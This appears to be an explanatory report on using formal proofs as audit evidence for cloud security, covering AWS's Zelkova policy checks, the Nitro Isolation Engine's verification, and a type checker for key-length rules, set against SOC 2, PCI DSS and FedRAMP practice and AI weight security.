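# Formal proofs as evidence in cloud security attestations and AI weight-security audits

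## What are a formal proof, a SOC report and a FedRAMP authorization?

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software that another company owns and runs. A customer of a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) cannot inspect the data center or read the provider's code, so the customer judges security mostly from evidence that others produce. That evidence is usually an audit, in which an independent firm examines the provider and signs an opinion. AWS also offers formal proofs, which are mathematical demonstrations that a model of a system has a stated property in every case the model covers.

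### A proof about one storage bucket

Suppose a company keeps files in a "bucket", AWS's word for a storage container, and writes an access policy with two rules. The first lets anyone logged in to the company's account, *c*, read the files. The second lets anyone read them if the request comes from the office network, a block *N* of 256 internet addresses. The company wants to know that no outsider can read the files.

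That wish has to become an exact statement, the specification: no request from an account other than *c* succeeds. The model is a simplified description of the system. Here a request is just a pair (*a*, *n*), where *a* is the sender's account and *n* the address it comes from, and a request succeeds exactly when

*a* = *c* or *n* ∈ *N*.

A violation would be a pair that meets this condition although *a* ≠ *c*. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values make a logical formula true, finds one immediately, because any foreign account with an office address qualifies. This means a visitor on the office Wi-Fi can read the files. If the company changes "or" to "and", a violation would require both *a* = *c* and *a* ≠ *c*, which is impossible. This contradiction proves that no violation exists for any account or address. Anyone with a solver can repeat the proof, which makes the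 result a machine-checked claim.

A tester would instead send requests to the bucket and check the responses. There are 2³² IPv4 addresses and the office has 2⁸ of them, so a request from an outside account at a random address would expose the hole in the original policy about once in 17 million tries. A thousand such tests would miss it 99.99% of the time. A good tester would try the office network early, but the solver can find the hole without anyone guessing where to look. Testing does have the advantage of running on the actual bucket.

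The proof is about the formula. It assumes that the storage service applies the policy as the formula represents it, that the login system does not authenticate a thief as a member of account *c*, and that nobody has left a second copy of the files in another bucket. The parts of the real system that must work correctly for the security claim to hold (the policy-checking code, the login system and the hardware under both) form the trusted computing base. An employee who left last year but still has a working login counts as an insider under this specification, so the solver will find no violation in that case.

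Solvers answer questions of this kind automatically. For larger objects, such as an operating system kernel, people usually write the proof in a proof assistant like Isabelle/HOL, and the assistant's small trusted core checks each step. According to AWS's *Provable security*, the company applies such methods to storage, networking, virtualization, identity and cryptography.

### How an audit arrives at an opinion

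An audit of this kind starts with a claim that an organization's management makes about the organization. Accountants call this claim an assertion, which O'Reilly's *Definitions of Terms* defines as a declaration about whether some subject matter meets a set of criteria. The organization operates controls, which are rules or mechanisms that meet a security requirement, to make the assertion true, and it keeps evidence that they work. The auditor examines the evidence and signs an opinion. The resulting document is called an attestation report.

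For example, METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* covers the platform on which METR, a nonprofit, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's management asserts that the platform's controls were suitably designed as of August 1, 2025. One control is a quarterly review of who has access to what. The audit firm, Insight Assurance, gathered evidence and agreed with management "in all material respects" in an opinion it signed on December 16.

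Such an opinion gives "reasonable assurance", which the Center for Audit Quality (2022), a body that represents auditors of US public companies, describes as high but not absolute. Auditors give the same level of assurance on a company's financial statements. Accountants also offer "reviews", which give only limited assurance, and "agreed-upon procedures", in which they report what they found and give no assurance. The Center warns that readers often miss the difference, and the parties to a contract may settle for agreed-upon procedures even where it demands an "audit".

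METR's auditor gives the standard reasons why its opinion cannot provide certainty: people make mistakes, people get around controls, and conditions change after the date of the opinion. The quality of the auditor also matters. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) says on its page about these services, *System and Organization Controls*, that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor's business practices and will act against any members it finds did not follow professional standards.

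### SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, the AICPA's name for a family of such engagements. The table combines the definitions in *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* with AWS's practice.

| Report | Subject | Readers | How often AWS issues one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 | Controls that bear on customers' financial reporting | Customers and their financial auditors | Quarterly |
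| SOC 2 | Controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy | Customers, partners and regulators who understand the system | Twice a year |
| SOC 3 | A summary of the SOC 2 report without internal details | Anyone | Twice a year |

Ernst & Young performs all three audits for AWS, and each report covers the previous 12 months, according to AWS's *SOC* page. A customer has to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports.

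Security teams usually ask for a SOC 2 report, but SOC 2 leaves the organization a lot of freedom, so a report means little until the reader knows what was in scope. The *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) names five categories of criteria, but management selects which of them apply, draws the boundary of the system and writes the controls. METR chose only security. OVHcloud, a cloud provider, chose security, availability and confidentiality for its 2025 SOC 3 report. AWS includes every category except processing integrity, and its spring 2026 reports cover 188 services, according to *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (Bajwa, Jain and Murphy, 2026). OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation* covers only one of the company's products.

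SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports each come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively over a period, typically six to 12 months according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025). METR's report is Type 1 and covers August 1, so the auditor's opinion would still be correct if METR had dropped its access reviews on August 2. OneTrust's report is Type 2, covers May 2025 through April 2026, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

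Auditors can't watch a control for a whole year, so they test a sample of items and infer the state of the rest. In *What is a SOC 2 Audit?*, the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice describes doing its Type 2 fieldwork on a sample of days from the audit period. A sample can easily miss rare failures. If a control failed on five days of the year and the auditor picked 25 days at random, the chance of missing all five failures would be about 70%.

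*Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a 2019 post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, argues that a proof can establish that no weak cryptographic key is in use anywhere in a system, whereas auditors traditionally aim for reasonable assurance that there is none. The post calls the proof a much higher bar. That is fair for this property, though Amazon sells the tools. But the two kinds of evidence cover different things. The proof is about a model of the system, and somebody still has to establish that the model includes every place where the system uses a key. Reasonable assurance is weaker, but it extends to matters that nobody has modeled, such as whether staff follow the key-handling procedure.

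The bucket proof is also easier to keep up to date than an audit report. AWS complains in *Security assurance*, a guide it now keeps for historical reference only, that audit reports are often out of date before publication. AWS's own SOC reports appear nine or ten weeks after the period ends, and METR's took four and a half months from the date it describes. The proof goes out of date too, as soon as anyone edits the policy, but a program can redo it after every edit, which isn't possible with an audit.

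### Who answers for which part

Under its shared responsibility model, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. In the bucket example, the customer writes the policy and AWS runs the service that enforces it. The proof covers the policy and assumes that the service enforces it correctly.

Audit reports are divided in the same way. METR's platform runs on AWS, which Insight Assurance did not examine. The firm's opinion holds only if AWS applied the controls that METR's design assumes. METR reviews AWS's attestation reports at least once a year. Anyone who relies on METR's report is therefore also relying on another firm's audit of AWS, and neither firm tested whether AWS applied the assumed controls in METR's case. Auditors are used to such conditions, so a proof that lists its assumptions should not seem strange to them, provided that the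 list is complete and somebody checks each item.

### Rules that prescribe the controls: PCI DSS, NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP

Some regimes give the organization less choice than SOC 2 does. PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, applies to organizations that store, process or transmit payment card data, and it sets the requirements itself, such as how to protect stored card numbers. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalog of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, from which federal agencies select the controls for their systems. One of these controls, AC-3 (access enforcement), requires a system to apply the permissions the organization has approved. The bucket policy would be part of the evidence for AC-3.

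FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government's program for vetting cloud services that agencies want to use. Its auditors are called assessors, as in PCI DSS. Congress gave the program a new legal basis at the end of 2022. According to FedRAMP, the White House budget office replaced its guidance entirely in July 2024.

On May 4, 2026, FedRAMP renamed the "FedRAMP authorization" a "FedRAMP Certification" because, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*, many people inside and outside government took an authorization to mean that the whole federal government had accepted the risk of using a service. An authorization meant only that the service had completed FedRAMP's process, as a certification does now, and each agency still decides for itself whether to operate a system that uses the service. FedRAMP also replaced the impact levels (low, moderate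 and high) with certification classes A to D. In the program's newer route, class B corresponds to low and class C to moderate, and class A is for pilots.

That newer route is FedRAMP 20x. It will replace Rev5, which relies on sets of SP 800-53 controls. FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 certifications after June 11, 2027, and existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028. *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that the Consolidated Rules for 2026 are now the central reference for how FedRAMP evaluates submissions. The rules took effect on July 4, with enforcement from January 1, 2027. Among other changes, they replace the provider's security plan with a record of the security decisions the provider actually made, because FedRAMP considers plans not particularly relevant to a certification that concerns outcomes.

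### The other kind of attestation

In computing, "attestation" has a second meaning, unrelated to accounting. Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. The chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key that only the chip holds. A remote party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. A match identifies the software but doesn't show whether the software is good. Remote attestation also can't supply the professional judgment that an accountant's attestation report contains.

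### Model weights

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, often many billions of numbers adjusted during training. They are stored in ordinary files, so anyone who copies the files has the model. A thief with enough hardware can run it without paying for the training, and can retrain it to remove refusals and other safeguards. The developer cannot monitor the stolen copy or take it back. RAND, a US research organization, grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5 by how strong an attacker the defenses should stop.

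AI developers already hold some of these audit reports. Anthropic lists SOC 2 Type I and Type II among the credentials for its commercial products, and OpenAI offers customers a 2026 SOC 2 Type 2 report. But a SOC 2 opinion addresses the commitments and requirements that the company has set for a service, and these need not include protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence agency. The cloud provider's report may not cover that protection either. AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024) covers Amazon Bedrock, which gives AWS customers access to AI models from several companies, but excludes the models themselves from the design of the controls it describes.

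Some claims about weights resemble the claim about the bucket. For example, "No account outside this list can read the weight files" is easy to turn into a formula. But an auditor of weight security also needs evidence for claims that are hard to formalize, such as "No engineer will carry the files out on a disk." When may a formal proof replace the samples, logs and interviews that an auditor would otherwise collect, and when can it only strengthen them?

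## What does AWS prove about its cloud, and under which assumptions?

AWS applies formal proof to its customers' settings, such as access policies and network rules, and to its own code. The settings change constantly, so programs check them automatically, often after every edit. The code changes more slowly, and engineers have used a proof assistant to write long proofs about a few critical parts of it. A policy check's usefulness to an auditor depends almost entirely on whether it tested the right property. The usefulness of a proof about code also depends on how much of the code it covers and what it assumes about the hardware and software the code relies on.

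### Turning an access policy into a formula

Zelkova is AWS's program for checking access policies. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) explains how it works.

An access policy is a list of statements. Each statement either allows or denies something. It names who is acting, the action, the resource and sometimes further conditions, such as the network a request comes from. AWS refuses every request by default. An allow statement opens access, a deny statement closes it again, and the order of the statements makes no difference. So a request succeeds exactly when it matches at least one allow statement and no deny statement:

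(Allow₁ ∨ Allow₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(Deny₁ ∨ Deny₂ ∨ …)

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Zelkova turns each statement into a smaller formula about the fields of a request. The wildcard pattern `files/*` becomes the condition that a file's name begins with "files/", and a block of internet addresses becomes a comparison of leading bits. The fields are variables, so the whole formula covers every possible request.

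Take the company from the earlier bucket example, with its account *c*, and give it a policy in this richer language:

- **Staff:** allow account *c* to read anything under "files/".
- **Drafts:** deny everyone, staff included, any reading under "files/drafts/".

The company also has a private network *v* inside AWS. A contractor with its own account works on that network, and the company is willing to let any machine there read the files. A request that travels through a private network carries a field with the network's name, and other requests lack the field.

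To keep the formulas short, consider only read requests. Write *p* for the sender's account, *r* for the name of the file, *e* for "the network field exists" and *n* for the value in that field. The company wants to rule out reads by outsiders who are not on its network:

Forbidden: *p* ≠ *c* ∧ ¬(*e* ∧ *n* = *v*)

The solver then looks for a request that the policy allows and the specification forbids, which means satisfying both at once:

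*p* = *c* ∧ *r* begins with "files/" ∧ ¬(*r* begins with "files/drafts/") ∧ *p* ≠ *c* ∧ ¬(*e* ∧ *n* = *v*)

As in the earlier example, *p* would have to both equal *c* and differ from it, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which serves as the proof.

The contractor still can't read anything, so an administrator adds an allow statement for the network. AWS's policy language has an operator for this, StringEquals, and a close relative, StringEqualsIfExists. The administrator picks StringEqualsIfExists, which compares the field only if the field is there:

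Network: *r* begins with "files/" ∧ (*e* ⇒ *n* = *v*)

The policy is now (Staff ∨ Network) ∧ ¬Drafts. This time the solver answers "satisfiable" and can supply a request as the counterexample:

*p* = a stranger's account, *r* = "files/budget.pdf", *e* = false

The file is under "files/" and is not a draft. The request has no network field, so the new statement has nothing to compare and allows it. Ordinary requests from the internet also lack this field, so anyone can now read everything except the drafts. With StringEquals, the statement would have required *e* ∧ *n* = *v*, which contradicts the definition of a forbidden request, and the solver would again have returned "unsatisfiable".

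Backes and colleagues describe the same trap in a message queue policy, where a condition that seems to restrict access to one sender lets anybody send messages if the sender field is missing. Zelkova correctly classified the policy as open to the world. In 2018 it did not yet show users an example of a request that the policy wrongly allowed, and the team listed this feature as future work.

Administrators can use Zelkova without writing formulas. Its basic operation determines whether one policy, *Y*, allows everything that another policy, *X*, allows, by having the solver search for a request that satisfies *X* ∧ ¬*Y*. A company can therefore write its specification as a policy that sets an upper bound on what anyone may do, and compare the real policy with that bound. An auditor who can read AWS policies can also read the specification. However, an administrator who misunderstands StringEqualsIfExists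 may use it in both the policy and the bound, and then the check passes.

Zelkova can also return "unknown", either because it cannot translate part of a policy or because the solvers run out of time. Wildcards cause much of the difficulty. Two standard solvers, Z3 and CVC4, could not determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. None does, because the first star in the looser pattern can absorb the extra "b". AWS wrote an extension of Z3 for such cases.

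Most real policies are much easier to analyze. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It ran its solvers in parallel and used the first answer, so anyone who relies on a result is trusting the solver that produced it and AWS's translation of the policy. An "unknown" result gives an auditor no evidence for or against the property being checked.

AWS decides each request by checking the policies attached to both the user and the resource, so a proof about the bucket's policy doesn't show what the company's user policies grant to its own people.

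### What counts as "public"

Few customers want to write specifications, so AWS builds one into most of its products, usually that a resource is not public. "Public" is hard to define. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, explain that AWS first extracts the trusted entities from a policy, such as particular accounts, networks or users. If the policy grants access to anyone outside that small set, it counts as public. A single office may use many internet addresses, so D'Antoni and colleagues describe a separate test for them, in which a policy is also public if it admits more addresses than a threshold.

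This is a sensible definition that a program can apply without asking the customer anything, but it is weaker than "no outsider can read the files". If an administrator mistypes an account number and grants access to a stranger, the policy still names one specific account, so it does not count as public. The office network from the earlier example, with its 256 addresses, could also count as non-public, depending on the threshold.

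AWS analyzes network paths in a similar way, with a tool named Tiros. Routes, firewall rules and gateways together determine whether traffic can get from one point to another. Tiros searches the configuration for a path, such as one from the open internet to a database server, without sending test traffic. If no path exists, the configuration rules out that connection. According to All Things Distributed, this takes milliseconds, compared with months or even years for a manual review of all data paths at a large company. The result assumes that the network equipment behaves as configured.

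Customers see the results of these tools through several products:

| Product | What it checks | Who chooses the specification |
|---|---|---|
| S3 Block Public Access | Whether a bucket policy grants public access | AWS |
| AWS Config rules | Whether buckets allow public reading or writing, and similar matters | AWS, with the customer selecting rules |
| IAM Access Analyzer | Who can reach a resource, and whether a new policy grants access that it shouldn't | AWS or the customer |
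| Cedar's analysis tools | Properties of policies in the customer's own applications | The customer |
| Amazon Inspector | Which machines the internet can reach, using Tiros | AWS |

In S3, AWS's storage service, Block Public Access rejects new bucket policies that would allow public access. If a bucket already has such a policy, Block Public Access cuts off everyone outside the bucket's account. AWS Config repeats its checks whenever a customer creates a resource or changes a policy. IAM Access Analyzer also lets customers validate access to a bucket before they deploy a change. Companies can write access rules for their own software in Cedar, an open-source language. AWS designed Cedar from the start so that solvers could analyze it.

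Outsiders can build such checkers without AWS's help. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes a checker that the software company Stedi built on Z3 to prove that accounts affiliated with Stedi can never reach customer data. The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* presents a simplified checker based on the 2018 paper, because some customers can't use Zelkova directly.

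The talk also argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for access policies. This is partly right, because a program that only searches for suspicious patterns would catch the StringEqualsIfExists mistake if somebody had put that pattern on its list. But the solver doesn't need the list, and checking a policy against known mistakes can't show an auditor that *no* forbidden request succeeds. The solver's check takes so little effort that I expect few auditors to turn it down.

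### A small program between virtual machines

When two customers rent virtual machines on the same physical server, the hypervisor, the program that divides the server into virtual machines, keeps them apart. An access policy can't do this. The Nitro Hypervisor has done it since 2017 on EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. It also contains device drivers, business logic and AWS-specific features, and its designers did not have verification in mind, so formally verifying the whole program would be very hard.

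AWS moved the isolation code into a separate, much smaller program, the Nitro Isolation Engine. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* traces the design to the "separation kernel", which the computer scientist John Rushby proposed in 1981. A separation kernel enforces the boundaries between compartments and leaves all other decisions to separate software. The Nitro Hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and how much memory each one gets, but it can no longer access a customer's machine directly. It has to send the engine a request, called a hypercall, which the engine checks before acting.

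The processor uses tables to translate a virtual machine's memory addresses into physical locations. According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), the engine isolates virtual machines mainly by controlling these tables. If the tables never map one customer's machine to another customer's private memory, the first machine has no address with which to read that memory. A compromised hypervisor could still request a bad table entry, and the engine would have to refuse the request.

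AWS announced the engine in December 2025 and released it in June 2026 on all instances that use its Graviton5 processor, where customers cannot switch it off. The proof may not apply to virtual machines that run on other processors. The proof covers only the engine, which is one component of Nitro, although AWS describes Nitro as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor.

### The four properties

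Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists what AWS has proved:

- **Confidentiality and integrity:** no unauthorized party can read or modify a virtual machine's private data.
- **Functional correctness:** every verified hypercall does what its specification requires.
- **Absence of runtime errors:** the code never runs into an error that would stop it.
- **Memory safety:** the code never reads or writes outside the memory it should be using.

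Engineers use one kind of proof to establish correctness, memory safety and the absence of runtime errors. They give each function a contract, consisting of a precondition *P* that must hold before the function runs and a postcondition *Q* that must hold afterwards. They then prove that whenever *P* holds beforehand, the function finishes without an error and *Q* holds afterwards.

To do this they work backwards. For a piece of code *C*, the weakest precondition wp(*C*, *Q*) is the least demanding condition under which *C* is certain to finish with *Q* true. The proof then has to establish

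*P* ⇒ wp(*C*, *Q*)

Suppose *C* adds two 64-bit numbers, *x* and *y*. A 64-bit result can't hold 2⁶⁴ or more, so the weakest precondition includes *x* + *y* < 2⁶⁴. If the contract only limits *x* and *y* to values below 2⁶⁴, the proof fails, and the engineers have found a possible overflow. If the contract limits each to at most 2⁶³ − 1, the proof succeeds.

One of the engine's contracts covers a virtual processor that tries to switch itself on. The processor must already be on to send this request, so the contract requires the engine to return the error code "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else in the system unchanged. The proof covers the entire modeled state, whereas a test would check the error code and perhaps a few other values.

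Proving confidentiality requires comparing two runs of a program that differ only in the secret, because a single run isn't enough to tell whether the secret has leaked. Amazon Science illustrates this with two machines, *A* and *B*, that each have a public and a private register. Both public registers hold 0, while the private register holds 0 in *A* and 1 in *B*. An observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register contains 1. Afterwards, the public register holds 0 in *A* and 1 in *B*, so the observer has learned the secret.

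Noninterference is the requirement that this never happens. Write *s* ≈ *t* if an observer cannot distinguish the states *s* and *t*, and let the same operation turn *s* into *s*′ and *t* into *t*′. Then the requirement is

*s* ≈ *t* ⇒ *s*′ ≈ *t*′

for every pair of states and every operation in the model. Since it holds for each operation, it holds for any sequence of them. The integrity theorem is simpler: an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other virtual machine unchanged.

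Strict noninterference would be too strong for a working cloud. A virtual machine that wants something from the hypervisor has to reveal what it wants, for example. AWS's theorem therefore makes an exception for information that a machine is permitted to release. In a simplified form, one can write this as

*s* ≈ *t* ∧ released(*s*) = released(*t*) ⇒ *s*′ ≈ *t*′

The theorem's value depends heavily on the definition of "released". If it included a machine's entire memory, the theorem would be true but useless. Nothing suggests that AWS defined it that way, but its short public summaries don't list the permitted releases, and an auditor would need to read the list. The auditor would also need to read the definition of the observer, which Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe as "expansive" in the abstract of a 2026 talk.

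### From Rust code to Isabelle/HOL

The engine is written in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Proving anything about Rust code requires a mathematical definition of what the code does. AWS provided one for a subset of Rust that it named μRust ("micro Rust"). μRust omits advanced features such as dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses at run time which version of a function to call, but it has enough features to write the engine.

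The meaning of each μRust construct is a mathematical object in Isabelle/HOL's logic, so engineers can state and prove contracts about the code there. They write the contracts in separation logic, which suits code that manipulates memory directly because it can describe the memory a function uses separately from the rest.

The confidentiality proof uses a simpler description of the engine, in which each hypercall happens in one indivisible step. A further proof connects this description to the detailed contracts. Without it, the confidentiality result would apply only to the simpler description.

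A Graviton5 processor has 192 cores, and several may need the engine at once, so the engine uses locks to keep them from interfering with one another. According to Mulligan, AWS proved the locks and related mechanisms correct with two other tools, Iris and Verus. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes Verus as an open-source program that checks Rust code against a specification, and lists key components of the engine among its uses at Amazon. Because the proofs use different tools, a reviewer would need to check that whatever the Isabelle proof assumes about a lock is exactly what the other proof establishes.

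The Isabelle models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines, reported by Mulligan on December 9, 2025, to about 330,000, reported by Chong and colleagues in 2026. These line counts indicate effort, not the strength of the result, because a longer proof may cover more of the engine or may just be less elegant.

Checking the proof is far easier than writing it. Isabelle checked the proof, then about 250,000 lines long, in half an hour on an ordinary laptop, according to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*. Isabelle has a small trusted core, so a mistake elsewhere in its software should not let a false proof through.

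An auditor with the files could therefore rerun the proof quickly. Understanding what it establishes would take much longer, because the specifications of the processor, the hypercalls and the security properties make up much of the text, and a human has to judge whether they are right.

### What the proof covers and what it assumes

In mid-2026, the proofs covered less than the engine's full correctness. The table combines the accounts by Saidi, Mulligan, and Chong and colleagues.

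| Part of the system | Status |
|---|---|
| Core hypercalls that start, run and tear down a virtual machine | Proved |
| Power management for virtual machines, and various utility hypercalls | Proved |
| Handling of aborts, which occur when a memory access or instruction fails | Proved in part |
| Locks and other concurrency mechanisms | Proved with separate tools |
| Management of PCI devices, and the virtual interrupt controller | Planned |
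| Rust compiler and hardware | Assumed correct |

PCI devices include the hardware through which a virtual machine reaches its disks and network, and the interrupt controller signals a processor when such a device needs attention. The gap matters because isolation is a property of the whole sequence of events over a virtual machine's lifetime. Saidi claims isolation only for sequences "covered by the verification". An ordinary virtual machine uses disks and a network, so it probably takes some steps that the proof does not yet cover. A bug in one of those steps could, in principle, leave memory in a state that the hypercall proofs assume cannot occur.

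The proof is still useful because the covered hypercalls do the most sensitive work, such as assigning memory to a machine and scrubbing it before another customer gets it. AWS also tests the engine in conventional ways and runs Kani, a tool that checks Rust code exhaustively up to a set limit. But an auditor who wants to rely on isolation as a whole needs other evidence for the device code, and should ask which release of the engine the current proof describes.

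The compiler assumption is that the Rust compiler correctly translates the source code into the machine instructions the server runs. The proof covers only the μRust source code, so if the compiler mistranslates a check, the server is insecure even though the source code is provably correct. The hardware assumption is that the chip behaves like the proof's model of the Graviton5 architecture. If it doesn't, the proof doesn't apply to the real server.

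Testing can partly support such assumptions. Isabelle can generate runnable code from some specifications, and AWS used this code in conformance tests, which check whether a model and an implementation behave alike. These tests have the usual limits of testing, but those limits apply only to the match between the model and the implementation.

Experience with the seL4 operating system kernel offers some encouragement. Its proof also started at around a quarter of a million lines in Isabelle. According to Amazon Science, its developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts, and they still use testing for unverified parts and for assumptions that cannot be formalized. The Nitro engine has been in general use only since June 2026, too short a time for a comparable record.

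AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* reports a separate, more modest proof about the Nitro Controller, which receives management commands over the network. The proof shows that the code for reading these messages has no memory-safety errors for any configuration file and any network input. An attacker therefore can't exploit a buffer overflow in that code with a malformed message. The proof doesn't cover well-formed commands from someone with stolen credentials, for which AWS relies on authentication, authorization and logging.

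### Leaks through timing and shared caches

A side channel reveals a secret through some indirect effect, such as the time a computation takes. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with more correct characters at the start takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure that time precisely can find a password of eight lowercase letters in at most 8 × 26 = 208 attempts, compared with up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion, by blind guessing.

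A noninterference proof can miss a timing leak if the observer in its model sees only the program's answer. Two wrong guesses then produce the same result, "rejected", and count as indistinguishable, even if one took longer. The theorem is correct, but a real attacker can also measure how long the program takes.

AWS does not claim in its summaries that the engine's theorems cover timing or processor caches. Side channels should therefore count as outside the proof unless the engine's white paper shows otherwise. Saidi refers readers to that paper for the assumptions.

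EC2's main defense is to limit what customers share. In most instance types, each virtual machine has its own processor cores for as long as it runs, so two customers never share the small, fast caches inside a core. On Graviton processors, each core runs only one thread, which prevents another common type of attack. AWS acknowledges that certain instance sizes can use parts of the larger last-level cache that another customer's machine also uses, though not at the same moment, and that cheaper "burstable" machines may run on the same core at different times. The hypervisor clears the previous machine's traces from the core at each switch.

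A customer who finds this insufficient can rent a physical server that no other customer uses. These are matters of hardware design and configuration, so an auditor needs evidence about them separate from the engine's proof.

Formal methods can cover timing. AWS proved that secrets have only a negligible influence on timing in s2n-tls, its open-source software for encrypted connections. But that proof uses a model that includes time and concerns a much more limited program. It gives no assurance about the caches of a server with many tenants.

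### What outsiders can inspect

The main independent examination of Nitro is a 2023 architecture review by the security firm NCC Group, which found no gaps in the design that would compromise AWS's security claims. The review covered the interfaces that AWS administrators use and the processes for building and maintaining them. It is relevant to whether an AWS employee could access customer data, which cannot be settled by the engine's theorems alone. The review predates the engine, so it did not cover the proof, which AWS announced more than two years later.

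AWS also makes a contractual commitment. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) states that no mechanism exists for anyone to log in to a Nitro server or read a virtual machine's memory, and that AWS's service terms contain the restrictions on operator access. A contract gives a customer some recourse if the claim turns out to be false, but it doesn't help the customer discover that. Wilson lists the terms under "Independent Validation of Our Claims", together with two AWS white papers and the NCC Group review, though only the review comes from an independent party.

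Proof specialists can examine some of the methods. AWS has published AutoCorrode, the general library it built for reasoning about μRust in Isabelle. *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026), presented at the programming-languages conference PLDI, offered exercises with examples from the project, including one on proving confidentiality. Specialists can use this material to judge whether the approach is sound, but they need the engine's own code, specifications and proof files to check the result.

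In June 2026 Saidi wrote that AWS planned to make the source code and formal proofs available to third parties for independent inspection. AWS could do this without publishing them, by letting selected reviewers inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that AWS had done either. A customer can already rerun a policy check with an independent solver, but for the engine, outsiders still depend on AWS's account of what Isabelle accepted.

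## Have auditors accepted formal proofs as evidence?

Yes, but the documented cases are few and narrow, and they all concern AWS. The fullest account is *Continuous compliance* (Kellogg, Schäf and colleagues, 2020). It describes how external auditors of seven AWS services switched from reading source code to accepting a program's output as evidence of compliance with one rule, which requires encryption keys to be at least 256 bits long.

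### Screenshots and samples

PCI DSS, the payment card standard, requires strong encryption. The assessor turns this into a control specific enough to test, such as "use 256-bit keys".

Kellogg and colleagues describe how companies usually show that their code follows such a rule. An internal compliance officer asks each engineering team for evidence. The developers search their code for the places that create keys and send screenshots or links. The auditor reads a random sample of these snippets and questions the team if anything looks wrong.

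Suppose a company's code creates keys in 10,000 places, 10 of which break the rule, and the auditor reads 25 snippets. Each violation has a 25 in 10,000 chance of being in the sample, so the chance that all ten escape is about

(1 − 25/10,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.975

The auditor misses every violation about 97.5% of the time. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to read roughly 2,600 snippets.

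If an auditor samples 25 items and all are clean, the auditor can be 90% confident that the failure rate is below about 9%. That limit is useful for quarterly access reviews, where an occasional late review does limited harm. It is much less useful for encryption keys, because an attacker may need only one weak key.

The calculation also assumes that the developers handed over all 10,000 snippets. If they overlooked some, no sample of any size can include those. This happened at AWS, where four services had given their auditors incomplete evidence because the developers hadn't realized that some of the code was relevant. The overlooked code doesn't seem to have contained short keys, since the program later found no violations in any of the core services subject to audit, but the auditors couldn't have known that at the time.

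Code also changes between audits. Kellogg and colleagues cite a study by Verizon's audit division in which only 52.5% of organizations with an active certificate passed their next audit without significant changes.

### How a type checker proves the rule

Most programmers use a type checker. It gives each variable a type, such as "integer" or "text", and rejects code that puts a value of the wrong type into the variable. Kellogg and colleagues extended Java's types to also describe which values a variable may hold, such as "an integer of at least 32".

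AWS's Key Management Service creates a key when a program calls it with a length in bytes. A 256-bit key has 32 bytes, so the tool's specification requires that number to be at least 32. For each call, the checker works out a set *S* that contains every value the number could have when the program runs, and accepts the call only if

*S* ⊆ {32, 33, 34, …}

Suppose a developer writes a function makeKey(*n*) that passes *n* on to the service. *n* could be any integer, including 16, so the checker issues a warning. The developer then adds an annotation stating that *n* is at least 32. The function now passes, but the checker enforces the annotation wherever makeKey is used, so it rejects any call to makeKey(16). A wrong annotation therefore causes a warning elsewhere and can't hide a violation. The checker assumes without proof only the specifications of the key libraries, which a verification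 engineer writes with a compliance officer.

The checker is designed to be sound, meaning it never accepts code that breaks the rule. Kellogg and colleagues rely on an existing theorem about this kind of type system and state that it extends to theirs, but omit the proofs for lack of space. So when a program passes, that proves the rule holds on every run, subject to the tool's assumptions. This proof is much simpler than the ones about the Nitro Isolation Engine, and nobody has to write it by hand.

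Because the checker is sound, it raises false alarms when it can't establish that harmless code is harmless. One AWS service contained a function that could create a 128-bit key, although no other code ever called it to do so. An auditor who saw only this function would have had good reason to worry. A developer resolved the false alarm by changing the function's type to allow only 256 bits and running the checker on all the code that called it.

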